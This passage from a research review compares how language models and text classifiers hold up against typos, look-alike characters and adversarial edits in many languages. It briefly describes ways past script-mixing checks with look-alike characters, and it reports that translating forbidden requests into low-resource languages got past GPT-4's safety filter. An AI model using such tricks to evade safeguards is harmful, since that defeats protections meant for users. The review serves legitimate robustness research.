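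The right replacement depends on the language. *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* replaces Arabic letters with their Persian equivalents, which is correct for Persian. In Arabic text, the same replacement would damage words that end in y, because the Persian letter has no dots at the end of a word. The name علي ("Ali") would look like على ("on"). Sindhi texts mix two code points for the letter h. The paper on the Sindhi tokenizer preserves both without specifying which is correct.

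### One script per word

A simpler defence rejects or repairs any word that mixes scripts, such as "pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters. Japanese words often mix scripts, though. 食べる ("eat") consists of one Chinese character and two letters of hiragana, one of the two Japanese syllable scripts. A program that kept only the hiragana would delete 食, the character that carries the meaning.

The Unicode standard avoids this mistake by treating some combinations of scripts as one writing system. It assigns each character a set of scripts and systems, then checks whether all the characters in the string share at least one. The characters of 食べる all belong to the Japanese system, so the word counts as having a single script. The Chinese word 卡拉OK ("karaoke") also passes, because the standard includes a system that combines traditional Chinese characters with Latin letters. The Japanese word Tシャツ ("T-shirt"),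 which combines a Latin letter with katakana, one of the two Japanese syllable scripts, passes only at the next, less strict level, which allows Latin letters with Japanese. The Russian compound IT-компания ("IT company") fails even the level after that, which doesn't allow Latin to be mixed with Cyrillic or Greek.

Allowing mixtures lets attackers swap similar characters between scripts. The katakana カ (ka) looks almost the same as the Chinese character 力 ("strength"), so an attacker could write カラス ("crow") with 力 as its first character. The altered word would still count as single-script Japanese. A Japanese defence would have to work out from the neighbouring characters which of the two the writer meant. In English, an attacker can get past the rule by replacing every letter, for example by writing "scope" as the Cyrillic string "ѕсоре".

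### The cost on clean text

There are few measurements of what these defences do to clean text in other scripts, and possibly none from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent figures are for normalisation designed for Indian languages. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) merges accepted variants such as अन्दर and अंदर, two spellings of the Hindi word for "inside". This changed up to 6% of the distinct words in a widely used dataset. A tokenizer trained on the normalised text needed 1.663 tokens per word on average, down from 1.695.

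For the Arabic script, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that merging look-alike letters can improve language models and translation. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (2022) trains models with and without normalisation and compares their quality on real text. This method would also suit testing defences, because a rule that damages ordinary words should lower the score.

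These gains come from rules written for the same languages used to test them, so they do not show that an English clean-up is harmless in other languages. Researchers could check for harm without an attack by running unaltered Hindi, Thai or Persian test texts through the clean-up and comparing the model's accuracy before and after.

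## How do models compare when the same noise is applied to many languages?

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far for one language or a few related ones, so success rates in Chinese and Hindi, for example, come from different methods as well as different scripts. Other studies apply the same noise program to many languages. In the most detailed study, typos lowered models' performance more on average in Russian, Bengali, Hindi and Arabic than in English, German or French. But the ranking changes with the model, the tasks and how results are counted, and it is unclear whether the script or the amount of training text causes the differences.

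### Typos from each language's keyboard

The study is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program, MulTypo, imitates slips of the fingers on a physical keyboard. It takes each language's keyboard layout from a public database and makes four kinds of typo:

- **Replacement** (28.25% of typos) exchanges a character for the one on the next key to the left or right.
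- **Deletion** (28.25%) leaves a character out.
- **Swaps** (28.25%) exchange two neighbouring characters, but only if different hands type them, since such slips often happen when the hands get out of step.
- **Insertion** (15.25%) adds an extra character.

MulTypo multiplies the typo rate by the number of words to set the number of typos, so a 50-word text gets five typos at a rate of 10%. A word's chance of getting a typo is proportional to the square root of its length and halves each time it gets one. The program never alters a word's first character and is more likely to alter later ones. It leaves digits and number words such as "three" alone so that a typo cannot change the quantities in a maths problem. MulTypo produces character noise, because it does not look for the most harmful edit.

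The twelve languages are Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. The paper counts seven scripts, but the list contains ten. Chinese is missing because a wrong key changes the pinyin, and therefore the list of characters to choose from, instead of replacing one character with its neighbour. Zhao and colleagues write that Chinese would need a method that imitates mistyped pinyin or a wrong choice from the list. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by having native speakers write the Chinese errors.

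### Do the typos look natural?

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo made the typos in half of the sentences, and the other half had random typos of the same four kinds, made without regard to the keyboard. For each half, the table shows how many of the 15 sentences the average rater found natural. It also shows how many raters were native or near-native speakers.

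| Language | MulTypo | Random typos | Native or near-native raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 | 28 of 28 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 | 13 of 15 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 | 10 of 15 |
| Greek | 8.07 | 5.93 | 11 of 15 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 | 11 of 15 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 | 7 of 15 |
| Georgian | 8.87 | 7.27 | 6 of 15 |
| Hebrew | 9.93 | 7.60 | 9 of 15 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 | 11 of 15 |
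| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 | 10 of 15 |
| Bengali | 8.87 | 6.20 | 7 of 15 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 | 12 of 15 |

Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did not beat random typos. Random typos did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues kept Arabic in the study but advise caution about its results. In Tamil, MulTypo beat random typos, but raters also found most of the altered sentences unnatural. In Armenian, Georgian and Bengali, more than half of the raters had only a basic command of the language, so they may not know which typos are common.

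Random typos do more harm than realistic ones. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of error on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, in English, German, French and Hindi. At a typo rate of 70%, the model solved 38.8% of school maths problems with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with errors collected from Wikipedia and 12.0% with random typos. MulTypo did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons, although the paper describes its effect as generally lying between the other two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen realistic typos in training. MulTypo also protects numbers and first letters, which may have helped if the other methods don't. The same typo rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and the Arabic results may be worse partly because the Arabic typos were less realistic.

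### Tasks and model size

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. Each family had three sizes, each with a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. Gemma and Qwen were trained on text in many languages, while OLMo was trained mostly on English.

The five tasks were XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another; reading questions and exam questions, both with four possible answers; school maths problems; and translation into and out of English. The typos appeared in the text of each item but not in the instructions.

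The damage depended on the task. On XNLI, a 10% typo rate hardly affected the Qwen models. On the reading questions, the same rate lowered their average from over 50 to about 45. Their maths average fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a 70% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues think that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simple classification.

Larger Gemma models were more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative drop in score was 9.9% for the smallest model, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. Qwen models showed no such trend, with drops of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and the strongest systems of 2026 may lose much less.

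A harder test, run only on the Qwen models, used 60 problems per language from AIME, an American mathematics competition. As the typo rate rose, accuracy fell more in Russian, and especially in Bengali, than in English, German or French. Each problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

### Results by language

The next table shows the average score on clean text, the average with typos at a rate of 10%, and the relative drop. A minus sign means the score rose. The table covers the eight languages with at least three of the five tasks, which leaves out Armenian, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil.

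| Language | Gemma | Drop | Qwen | Drop | OLMo | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 | −2.0% | 62.3 → 58.8 | 5.6% | 57.5 → 55.8 | 3.0% |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 | 1.5% | 52.9 → 50.8 | 4.0% | 40.9 → 38.3 | 6.4% |
| French | 53.6 → 52.1 | 2.8% | 54.8 → 53.0 | 3.3% | 46.3 → 43.4 | 6.3% |
| Greek | 55.3 → 55.4 | −0.2% | 47.6 → 44.5 | 6.5% | 39.1 → 37.1 | 5.1% |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 | 11.9% | 55.0 → 52.4 | 4.7% | 41.9 → 35.3 | 15.8% |
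| Arabic | 51.3 → 46.3 | 9.7% | 47.2 → 44.6 | 5.5% | 30.6 → 28.5 | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 45.6 → 41.3 | 9.4% | 41.0 → 36.9 | 10.0% | 26.9 → 24.6 | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 | 10.6% | 38.3 → 31.6 | 17.5% | 20.3 → 19.1 | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages with much training data and a familiar script, and that English is among the most robust languages in all three model families. English was the most robust for Gemma and OLMo, but for Qwen, four languages, including Russian and Arabic, lost a smaller share of performance than English.

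Gemma's gain of 1.1 points in English is almost certainly chance, because typos should not make questions easier. This suggests that gaps of about a point between languages mean little.

The translation results support the idea that models handle typos better in English. Scores fell less when models translated English text with typos into other languages than when they translated text with typos from other languages into English. But the output language also differs, so the two sets of scores do not measure the same skill.

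### How the measure changes the ranking

Typos caused a smaller relative drop in OLMo's score in Bengali (5.9%) than in French (6.3%), but its clean Bengali score was only 20.3, and some of that may have come from guessing. Guessing gets about 25% on two of the four Bengali tasks (reading and exam questions) and close to nothing on the other two (maths and translation), which averages 12.5 if the tasks count equally. OLMo scored only 7.8 points above that level, and typos removed 1.2 of those points, or 15%.

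The next table repeats this calculation for all eight languages. Three languages lack some of the tasks, so the guessing level varies.

| Language | Tasks | OLMo, clean | Guessing | Points lost | Relative drop | Share lost of the score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 3.0% | 4% |
| German | 5 | 40.9 | 16.7 | 2.6 | 6.4% | 11% |
| French | 5 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 6.3% | 10% |
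| Greek | 3 | 39.1 | 19.4 | 2.0 | 5.1% | 10% |
| Russian | 4 | 41.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 15.8% | 24% |
| Arabic | 5 | 30.6 | 16.7 | 2.1 | 6.9% | 15% |
| Hindi | 5 | 26.9 | 16.7 | 2.3 | 8.6% | 22% |
| Bengali | 4 | 20.3 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 5.9% | 15% |

Bengali is the least affected language in points lost, the third least affected by relative drop, and the third most affected by the share of its above-guessing score that was lost. The last figure is rough because a weak model can score worse than guessing, and losing or gaining one more point by chance would move it to 28% or 3%. These results suggest that OLMo knows too little Bengali for us to measure how well it handles typos in the language.

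The order of languages also changes in the other families when the drop is measured in points instead of relative to the clean score. On average over the three families, scores fell most in Russian (5.3 points), followed by Bengali (4.3), Hindi (3.6) and Arabic (3.2). French, German, Greek and English lost between 1.4 and 2.1 points. Bengali has the largest relative drop because its clean scores are lower. Qwen lost 3.5 points in English, more than in Russian, Arabic or Greek.

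The limit on answer length may also distort the clean scores. Zhao and colleagues cut off maths answers after 200 tokens and translations after 100. If a tokenizer needs more tokens for the same content in Bengali than in English, Bengali answers would reach the limit sooner, and the model would lose points for an unfinished answer even if it had understood the question.

### Errors from Wikipedia

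A second study reached the opposite conclusion about English. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real errors from the edit histories of 320,000 Wikipedia pages. They kept word pairs in which an editor had replaced one word with the other at edit distance 1. The collection, WikiTypo, has 15,000 entries for German but only 3,300 for Hindi. Some entries are changes of verb form rather than typing errors. In one German example, hören ("hear") becomes hörten ("heard"), and in a French one, veux ("want", used with "I") becomes veut (used with "he" or "she").

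They trained nine multilingual models, with 179 million to 13 billion parameters, on clean examples of three tasks and then tested them on noisy ones. The languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Turkish and Hindi. The tasks were XNLI, sorting spoken-style commands by purpose, and finding names of people, places and organisations. The name-finding test excluded Hindi and used simulated keyboard typos, because the Wikipedia errors seldom involve names.

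English lost the most points in seven of the nine models. The next table gives the XNLI results for mBERT and the largest version of mT5. The fifth column is mT5's loss divided by the share of words altered, which assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the noise.

| Language | Words altered | mBERT, points lost | mT5, points lost | mT5, points lost per 10% of words altered | Tokens in mT5's training text (billions) |
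|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 10.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2,733 |
| Spanish | 11% | 8.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 433 |
| German | 13% | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 347 |
| French | 11% | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 318 |
| Turkish | 15% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 71 |
| Hindi | 9% | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 24 |

The languages received different amounts of noise because the program could alter only words that had an error in the collection. Hindi got about two thirds as much as English. After adjusting for this, mT5's performance dropped most in Hindi, the language with the least training text and the only one in the table with a different script. But mBERT's performance dropped least in Hindi before the adjustment, and after it the drops in Hindi and Turkish were about equally small.

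The kind of noise also differed by language. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues counted 4,475 altered verbs in the English XNLI test, compared with 2,227 to 2,537 in Spanish, German and French. A wrong verb probably changes a sentence's meaning more than a wrong adverb does, so this may partly explain why performance suffered in English.

Even as a share of the clean score, mBERT's loss was three times as large in English (12.9%) as in Hindi (4.2%), so the choice between points and relative drops does not explain why the two studies disagree. The unequal noise and the difference in training are more likely causes. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained every model on each task in all the languages, while Zhao and colleagues gave the models only three examples in the prompt.

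Losses measured in points also mislead when models start from different clean scores. In the test with names, the largest mT5 lost 1.9 points and mBERT lost 3.9, but each lost 4.3% of its score, because mT5 scored 45.2 on clean text and mBERT 90.2. On XNLI, mT5 did hold up better, losing fewer points on average (4.4 against 6.5) from a higher clean score.

A smaller gap between clean and noisy scores can also be misleading, because the clean score may have fallen. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained BLOOM on noisy examples of the task with names, the gap in English shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4. The score on noisy text rose by only 0.5 points, and the rest of the change came from a lower score on clean text. In Spanish, the score on noisy text rose by 2.7 points.

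### Edits meant for every writing system

In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve detectors, programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Their benchmark has 3.46 million texts in English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. For one group of tests, they altered a random 15% of the words in each text by repeating a character, deleting characters, replacing characters with look-alikes or inserting invisible characters. Wu and colleagues call these edits attacks, but they are character noise because the words are chosen at random. They describe the method as independent of language and writing system.

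The program can run on any Unicode text, but the same edit can have different effects in different languages. Wu and colleagues repeat characters to imitate a key pressed twice. When someone types Chinese with pinyin, pressing a key twice changes the pinyin and would not normally turn 不 into 不不. They also describe the invisible characters as invisible to readers of every language, but one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, has a visible effect in the Arabic script.

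Wu and colleagues compared the languages by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Under attack, the average ranged from 41.1 in Russian to 46.8 in Chinese. They interpret this as general stability across languages.

This average is a poor measure of the effect of character noise. It includes four attacks that paraphrase the text, from replacing about 15% of its tokens to translating it into another language and back, and it doesn't subtract the scores on unaltered text, where Russian was already the weakest language. It also combines detectors that barely react to character noise with detectors that fail almost completely, which will make the average look similar in every language. When the detectors had to tell human from machine text, character noise lowered one trained classifier's score only from 99.96 to 98.26, but a detector that relies on how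 predictable each word is to a language model fell from 69.05 to 36.37. Giving every text the same label would score about 33 if the two kinds are equally common.

Results also varied more from attack to attack in Chinese and Arabic (a standard deviation of about 24 points) than in the Indo-European languages (about 20). This fits the idea that the same list of edits affects these two scripts very differently.

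### Script or training data?

In MulTypo's table, the effects of script and amount of training data are hard to separate. The three languages in the Latin script (English, German and French) all have plenty of training text, while most of the others have a different script and less text. To tell the effects apart, researchers need Latin-script languages with little training text, or languages in other scripts with plenty.

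Russian and Greek both use non-Latin alphabets, but Russian has a lot of training text, and models have probably seen far less Greek. If the amount of training text were decisive, models should lose more in Greek than in Russian, and if an unfamiliar alphabet were decisive, they should lose more in both than in German. Gemma lost 6.8 points in Russian and nothing in Greek, which fits neither explanation. Qwen lost more in Greek (3.1 points) than in Russian (2.6).

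Part of the gap in Gemma comes from the tasks, because the Russian average includes the maths problems, which are very sensitive to typos, and the Greek average does not. But maths cannot explain the whole gap. For maths alone to lower the four-task Russian average by 6.8 points, the maths score would have had to fall by 27 points. Gemma's instruction-tuned models lost only about 15 points on maths, averaged over the languages, at four times the typo rate. A more plausible fall of 10 points would explain 2.5 of the 6.8 points.

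Polish uses the Latin script but has less training text than English or German. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) attacked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a small Polish classifier on each task and used it to estimate which words mattered most. They then altered between one and ten of those words and gave the texts to the larger models. This takes less computation than searching with the larger models, but the classifier may pick words that those models do not rely on.

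The table gives each model's accuracy on clean text, followed by the attack success rate for keyboard typos, averaged over the number of words altered. Bielik is a model made for Polish.

| Task | Bielik | Mistral | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract terms | 54%, 28.5% | 54%, 7.6% | 45%, 33.3% |
| Product ratings from 1 to 5 | 50%, 19.6% | 49%, 17.5% | 47%, 34.6% |
| Cyberbullying | 65%, 45.2% | 82%, 34.8% | 87%, 14.8% |
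| Opinion in medical and hotel reviews | 40%, 30.2% | 68%, 2.8% | 69%, 5.1% |
| Opinion in product and university reviews | 33%, 43.2% | 66%, 7.5% | 67%, 13.7% |

Many of these rates mean little because the models could hardly do the tasks. The contract task has two possible answers, and none of the models got more than 54% right. In the cyberbullying task, one classifier that gave every text the same label was right 86.6% of the time, about as often as Llama.

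The most useful figures are for Mistral and Llama on the last two tasks, where both were correct about two thirds of the time and attack success rates were between 2.8% and 13.7%. Bielik did much worse on those tasks, both on clean text and under attack, so a model built for a language is not necessarily more robust in it. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any small edit.

These results do not show whether the Latin script protects Polish, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran no English tests for comparison. They also did not have readers check the altered texts, and they warn that changing the most important words may make a text hard to understand even for people.

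Leaving out accents can turn one Polish word into another, as when kąt ("angle") becomes kat ("executioner"). But leaving them out changed only 0.3% to 2.7% of Mistral's correct answers.

The WikiTypo results for Turkish are also evidence against training data as the main cause. Turkish uses the Latin script, and mT5's training data contained about a fifth as much Turkish as German. Yet on XNLI, six of the seven models tested on both languages lost fewer points on Turkish than on German, even though the Turkish text had more noise.

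The models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained on equal shares of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi still lost different amounts of performance across those languages. Results can also differ between languages that share a script, such as Hindi, Marathi and Bodo.

### A test that could separate the causes

Researchers could isolate the effect of the script by training two copies of a model on the same text in two scripts. Serbian would suit this test because its readers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the spellings correspond almost letter for letter. Researchers could then put the same typo into both versions, and any difference in the loss would come from the script or from how the tokenizer handles it. Both Serbian scripts are alphabets, so Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin letters would be a stronger contrast, but some edits have no exact counterpart. Deleting the vowel sign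 from बे (be) leaves ब (ba), while deleting the e from "be" leaves "b".

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would vary only the amount of text in one language and script, for example 1, 10 and 100 billion words of Russian. If the loss shrank steadily as the text grew, they could estimate how much of the gap between Russian and Bengali comes from the amount of data.

Both experiments would need to hold several other things constant:

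- **The questions.** Each language should have the same tasks, translated from the same originals.
- **The strength of the noise.** A rate of 10% of words does not change texts equally in all languages. Researchers could instead set each rate at the point where readers still recover, say, 95% of the altered words.
- **The tokenizer.** Its vocabulary should cut both versions into about the same number of pieces per word. Otherwise the experiment also compares how well the tokenizer fits each script.
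- **The starting score.** Researchers could count only questions that the model answers correctly on clean text in every language, and report separately how often typos turn a wrong answer into a right one.
- **Chance in training.** Each version needs several training runs, since Altıntaş and colleagues got noticeably different drops from the same model trained three times.

Training so many models takes a lot of compute. Rerunning MulTypo's comparison on only the reading questions would take less, and those questions exist in parallel translations for all twelve languages. This would test Greek and Russian on the same questions, and the comparison could also include Armenian, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil.

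## How much robustness testing exists outside English?

Researchers test language systems against attacks almost entirely in English. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 80 papers on such attacks. English appears in 78 of them, and 72 use no other human language. Work in other languages has grown since then, but few of the studies can be compared with one another.

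### Counting the languages

Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the main computational linguistics conferences, for "security" combined with words such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They kept the papers whose title or abstract was clearly about attacks or defences, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. To check coverage, they followed citations from 11 widely cited papers and found about 200 security papers at the same conferences. Their sample contains 70 of these, or about 35%.

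The survey covers more than altered inputs. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger later changes its behaviour. In a reconstruction attack, someone recovers private text from the numbers a model computes. The paper's appendix lists the languages of every study, which gives these counts:

| Type of attack | Papers | Include English | Include another human language | Include a non-Latin script |
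|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 33 | 31 | 5 | 4 |
| Backdoors | 33 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | 14 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 78 | 8 | 6 |

The survey includes 22 human languages, but 14 of them, including Thai, Hindi, Urdu and Tamil, come from only two papers, a backdoor study and a reconstruction study. The papers on altered inputs cover only seven: English, Chinese, Japanese, French, German, Arabic and Tibetan.

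Even the four papers on altered inputs in non-Latin scripts contain little about character edits. One presents a toolkit, one attacks translation systems, and one replaces Arabic words with synonyms. The fourth presents TSAttacker, a Tibetan attack that replaces whole syllables. Lent and colleagues call it the only work in the sample on a truly low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text and few language tools. That depends on the cutoff, since the backdoor study includes Javanese.

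The sample leaves out several attacks on non-Latin scripts, including those by Alshemali and Kalita on Arabic and by Liu and colleagues on Chinese. It also ends in 2024, before the MulTypo study of twelve languages. The 97% figure for English therefore fairly represents the main conferences up to 2024, but the list of languages is incomplete. In a later review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) cover risks, biases and safeguards more broadly and provide an online dashboard that they can keep updating.

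Counting the languages studied can also exaggerate how much researchers know about them. In *Beyond Weaponization*, Lent (2025) points out that many security studies use low-resource languages to get around protections built for English. In one experiment, translating forbidden requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safety filter in 79% of cases, compared with less than 1% in English. Such experiments show that the filter is weak, but they don't test whether a model misreads a misspelled message from someone who speaks the language.

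### What the standard toolkits support

Toolkits let researchers run published attacks without writing the code themselves. The best-known ones support at most two languages, according to the researchers who built the Tibetan attacks:

| Toolkit | What it tests | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | text classifiers | English, later also Chinese |
| OpenAttack | text classifiers | English, Chinese |
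| TextFlint | robustness of language models in general | English, Chinese |
| SeqAttack | finding names in text | English |
| RobustQA | question answering | English |

Sources disagree about which languages TextAttack supports. Cao and colleagues call it an English toolkit in the TSAttacker paper, while *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists both English and Chinese. The toolkit probably gained its Chinese attacks after its release in 2020. According to Lent, it can replace Chinese characters with others that sound or look alike, so its Chinese support includes character edits as well as synonyms.

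A researcher who wants to attack a Hindi, Thai or Arabic classifier therefore has to supply the edits. Liu and colleagues are optimistic that their procedure for Chinese will work for other languages, but it needs resources such as a word-splitting program and a dictionary of meanings, and many languages lack some of these.

### Why there is so little testing

Lent's own experiment shows what happens when language tools are missing. She adapted TextFooler to 70 languages from English, where the attack replaces important words with synonyms. The English version skips function words, takes synonyms from a resource built for finding them, checks that each replacement is the same part of speech as the original word, and uses a sentence encoder to choose the altered text closest to the original.

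Most of the 70 languages have no list of function words, so Lent dropped the step that uses one. She also dropped the part-of-speech check, because taggers were readily available for only 45 of the languages. For synonyms she used fastText, which covers all 70 languages and places words that occur in similar contexts close together, though it was not designed to find synonyms. Because most of the languages have no sentence encoder, her version keeps the first altered text that changes the label instead of the one most similar to the original. Some of the altered texts contain grammatical errors, such as a wrong ending in a Danish example.

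Unlike word attacks, character attacks don't need synonyms or parts of speech, but someone has to compile a list of plausible replacements for each character. Ghosh and colleagues had an expert do this for nine Indian scripts. The lack of synonym lists therefore explains the shortage of word attacks better than the shortage of character attacks.

Studying an attack on a classifier requires labelled texts to train and test the classifier, and few such texts exist outside English. Lent used two collections that cover all 70 languages. The next table compares them with three collections common in English studies.

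| Collection | Texts | Training texts | Test texts | Average words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi1500, 70 languages | Bible verses | 860 | 111 | 28 |
| SIB200, 70 languages | news and travel guides, among others | 701 | 204 | 21 |
| AG News, English | news | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 |
| IMDB, English | film reviews | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp, English | customer reviews | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 |

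With 111 test texts, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 59%. With 7,600 texts, the range is about 49% to 51%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. A sample of 111 texts is too small to rank 70 languages unless the differences between them are large.

Researchers often fill the gap with translated text. The Tibetan sentiment collection, for example, is 10,000 sentences translated from Chinese. Lent warns that translated text is simpler than text originally written in the language, so models tend to score better on it than they would in real use. Her own two collections are also largely translated.

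A shortage of native readers limits testing outside English. Ghosh and colleagues had readers for only two of their twelve languages, and MulTypo had few fluent raters for Georgian. Without such readers, a study has to use automatic similarity scores, which are unreliable.

The Tibetan news collection put a space between syllables where Tibetan spelling requires the tsheg mark. Earlier researchers removed the spaces before training the multilingual model CINO on it, which left nothing between the syllables. Cao and colleagues trained two sizes of CINO on versions with spaces, with nothing and with the tsheg. On news titles, the smaller model was right 66.2% of the time with spaces, 66.0% with nothing and 67.6% with the tsheg, and the larger model was right 67.9%, 68.6% and 70.4% of the time. Both models did slightly better with the tsheg than with either alternative.

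An attack that splits text at spaces would treat a correctly written Tibetan title as a single word, so it would have no other words to rank it against.

Lent and colleagues describe a conflict between two research traditions. Security researchers generally feel free to probe software on their own machines, while researchers who work on small languages increasingly seek the consent of the community that speaks them. Testing a language without consent may treat it as mere experimental material, but waiting for consent may leave its speakers exposed to attacks. Their survey does not measure how many studies this conflict has prevented.

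### Seventy languages at once

Lent's experiment is the broadest recent one, covering 70 languages, of which 29 are low-resource, 33 medium-resource and 8 high-resource. It uses the same two topic-classification tasks and the same attacks in every language. One attack changed about 14% of the words in a text on average, and a second translated each text into Zulu and back.

Lent concludes that models built for a single language often have too few parameters to be secure, and that multilingual models help, but not always. Her evidence is about whole words, and she left out character edits, which she considers hard to carry over from one script to another.

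Lent's claim to have made the first study of language-model security for low- and medium-resource languages "in their own right" holds only for studies that cover many such languages together. TSAttacker had already tested Tibetan for its own sake, and the survey that Lent co-wrote a few months before this study singles out TSAttacker for that reason.

### A Bangla benchmark without character edits

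*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on four collections of Bangla (Bengali) comments and news, with each text labelled positive, negative or neutral. It introduced three attacks. The first paraphrases the whole text with a Bangla language model, the second translates it into English and back, and the third hides an important word and has XLM-R fill the blank. The study also used two attacks from English research, TextFooler and BAE (which, like the third attack, fills blanks with a language model).

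None of the benchmark's five methods edits characters, so the benchmark doesn't directly test misspelled Bangla. In one example, though, a comment contained "pagol" ("crazy") in Latin letters, as people often write Bangla online. The paraphrase put the word into Bengali letters and added one other word, and the model's label changed from negative to neutral. An adequate test of Bangla spelling would have to include such switches between scripts.

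Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models further on attacked texts, comparing paraphrases, back-translations and all the attack families together. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded, averaged over models and collections.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
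| Word swap with XLM-R | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest rates, apart from one tie, but the gaps are between 0 and 4.5 points, and every model was trained only once. More importantly, the table leaves out untrained models, so it cannot show how much any of the training helped. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and say the missing comparison is under way.

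The paper also reports a separate test on one untrained model, BanglaBERT. Paraphrases succeeded on about 13% of texts, no more often than against the trained models. The word swap succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts, compared with 0.0% for BanglaBERT after training. Either training stopped this attack completely or the two tests differed in some other way. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the paper describes the attack as close to ineffective in general.

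Nobody checked whether readers would still give the altered texts their original labels. The automatic check required a LaBSE similarity of at least 0.7, but Ahmed and colleagues concede that LaBSE can overrate the similarity of very short Bangla texts. They also show a successful paraphrase that changed the original's meaning.

They claim their study is new because no earlier one combined a set of Bangla attacks with a defence that measurably restores robustness. Without the missing column, their own study does not yet meet that description. They also write that nobody had systematically examined the robustness of Bangla models, although Ghosh and colleagues had attacked four models in Bangla with both character edits and synonyms. Their comparison with earlier work lists HotFlip and TextBugger as having no defence, but the studies that introduced these two attacks also tested defences.

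### A Tibetan test set checked by readers

Cao and colleagues built a Tibetan test set, AdvTS, from the three Tibetan attacks TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater:

1. They trained classifiers for news titles and for sentiment from Tibetan-BERT and from three sizes of CINO.
2. They ran the three attacks on the Tibetan-BERT classifiers.
3. They discarded every text whose edit distance from the original was more than 10% of its length.
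4. Three raters scored each remaining text from 1 to 5. A 4 means that a reader who looks carefully for five seconds finds only a slight change, and a 5 means that the reader finds none. A text entered the set only if all three raters gave it a 4 or 5.
5. They tested the CINO classifiers on the texts that remained.

The accepted texts that the TSCheater study lists for each attack total 593, or 17% of the successful attacks. This is close to the result for AdvGLUE, a well-known English test set, where about 90% of automatically generated texts changed the meaning or led raters to disagree.

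The three CINO models, from smallest to largest, scored 56.1%, 55.7% and 57.3% on AdvTS. With about 600 texts, these differences could easily be due to chance. The two larger models averaged about 71% and 75% on ordinary validation texts for the same two tasks, so their scores appear to drop by 16 to 18 points on AdvTS. The true drop may be larger, because AdvTS contains only texts that Tibetan-BERT got right before the attack, and these are probably easier than average.

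The texts in the fixed set were chosen to fool Tibetan-BERT, so a newer model may resist them and still fail on others. Cao and colleagues therefore designed the procedure as a loop that researchers can repeat whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. They say they were the first to explore how robustness test sets can evolve, but they credit a 2019 study with the beginnings of the idea. In that study, people wrote questions to defeat one model, then wrote new ones against stronger models. The claim that AdvTS is the first Tibetan test set of its kind is narrower and more plausible.

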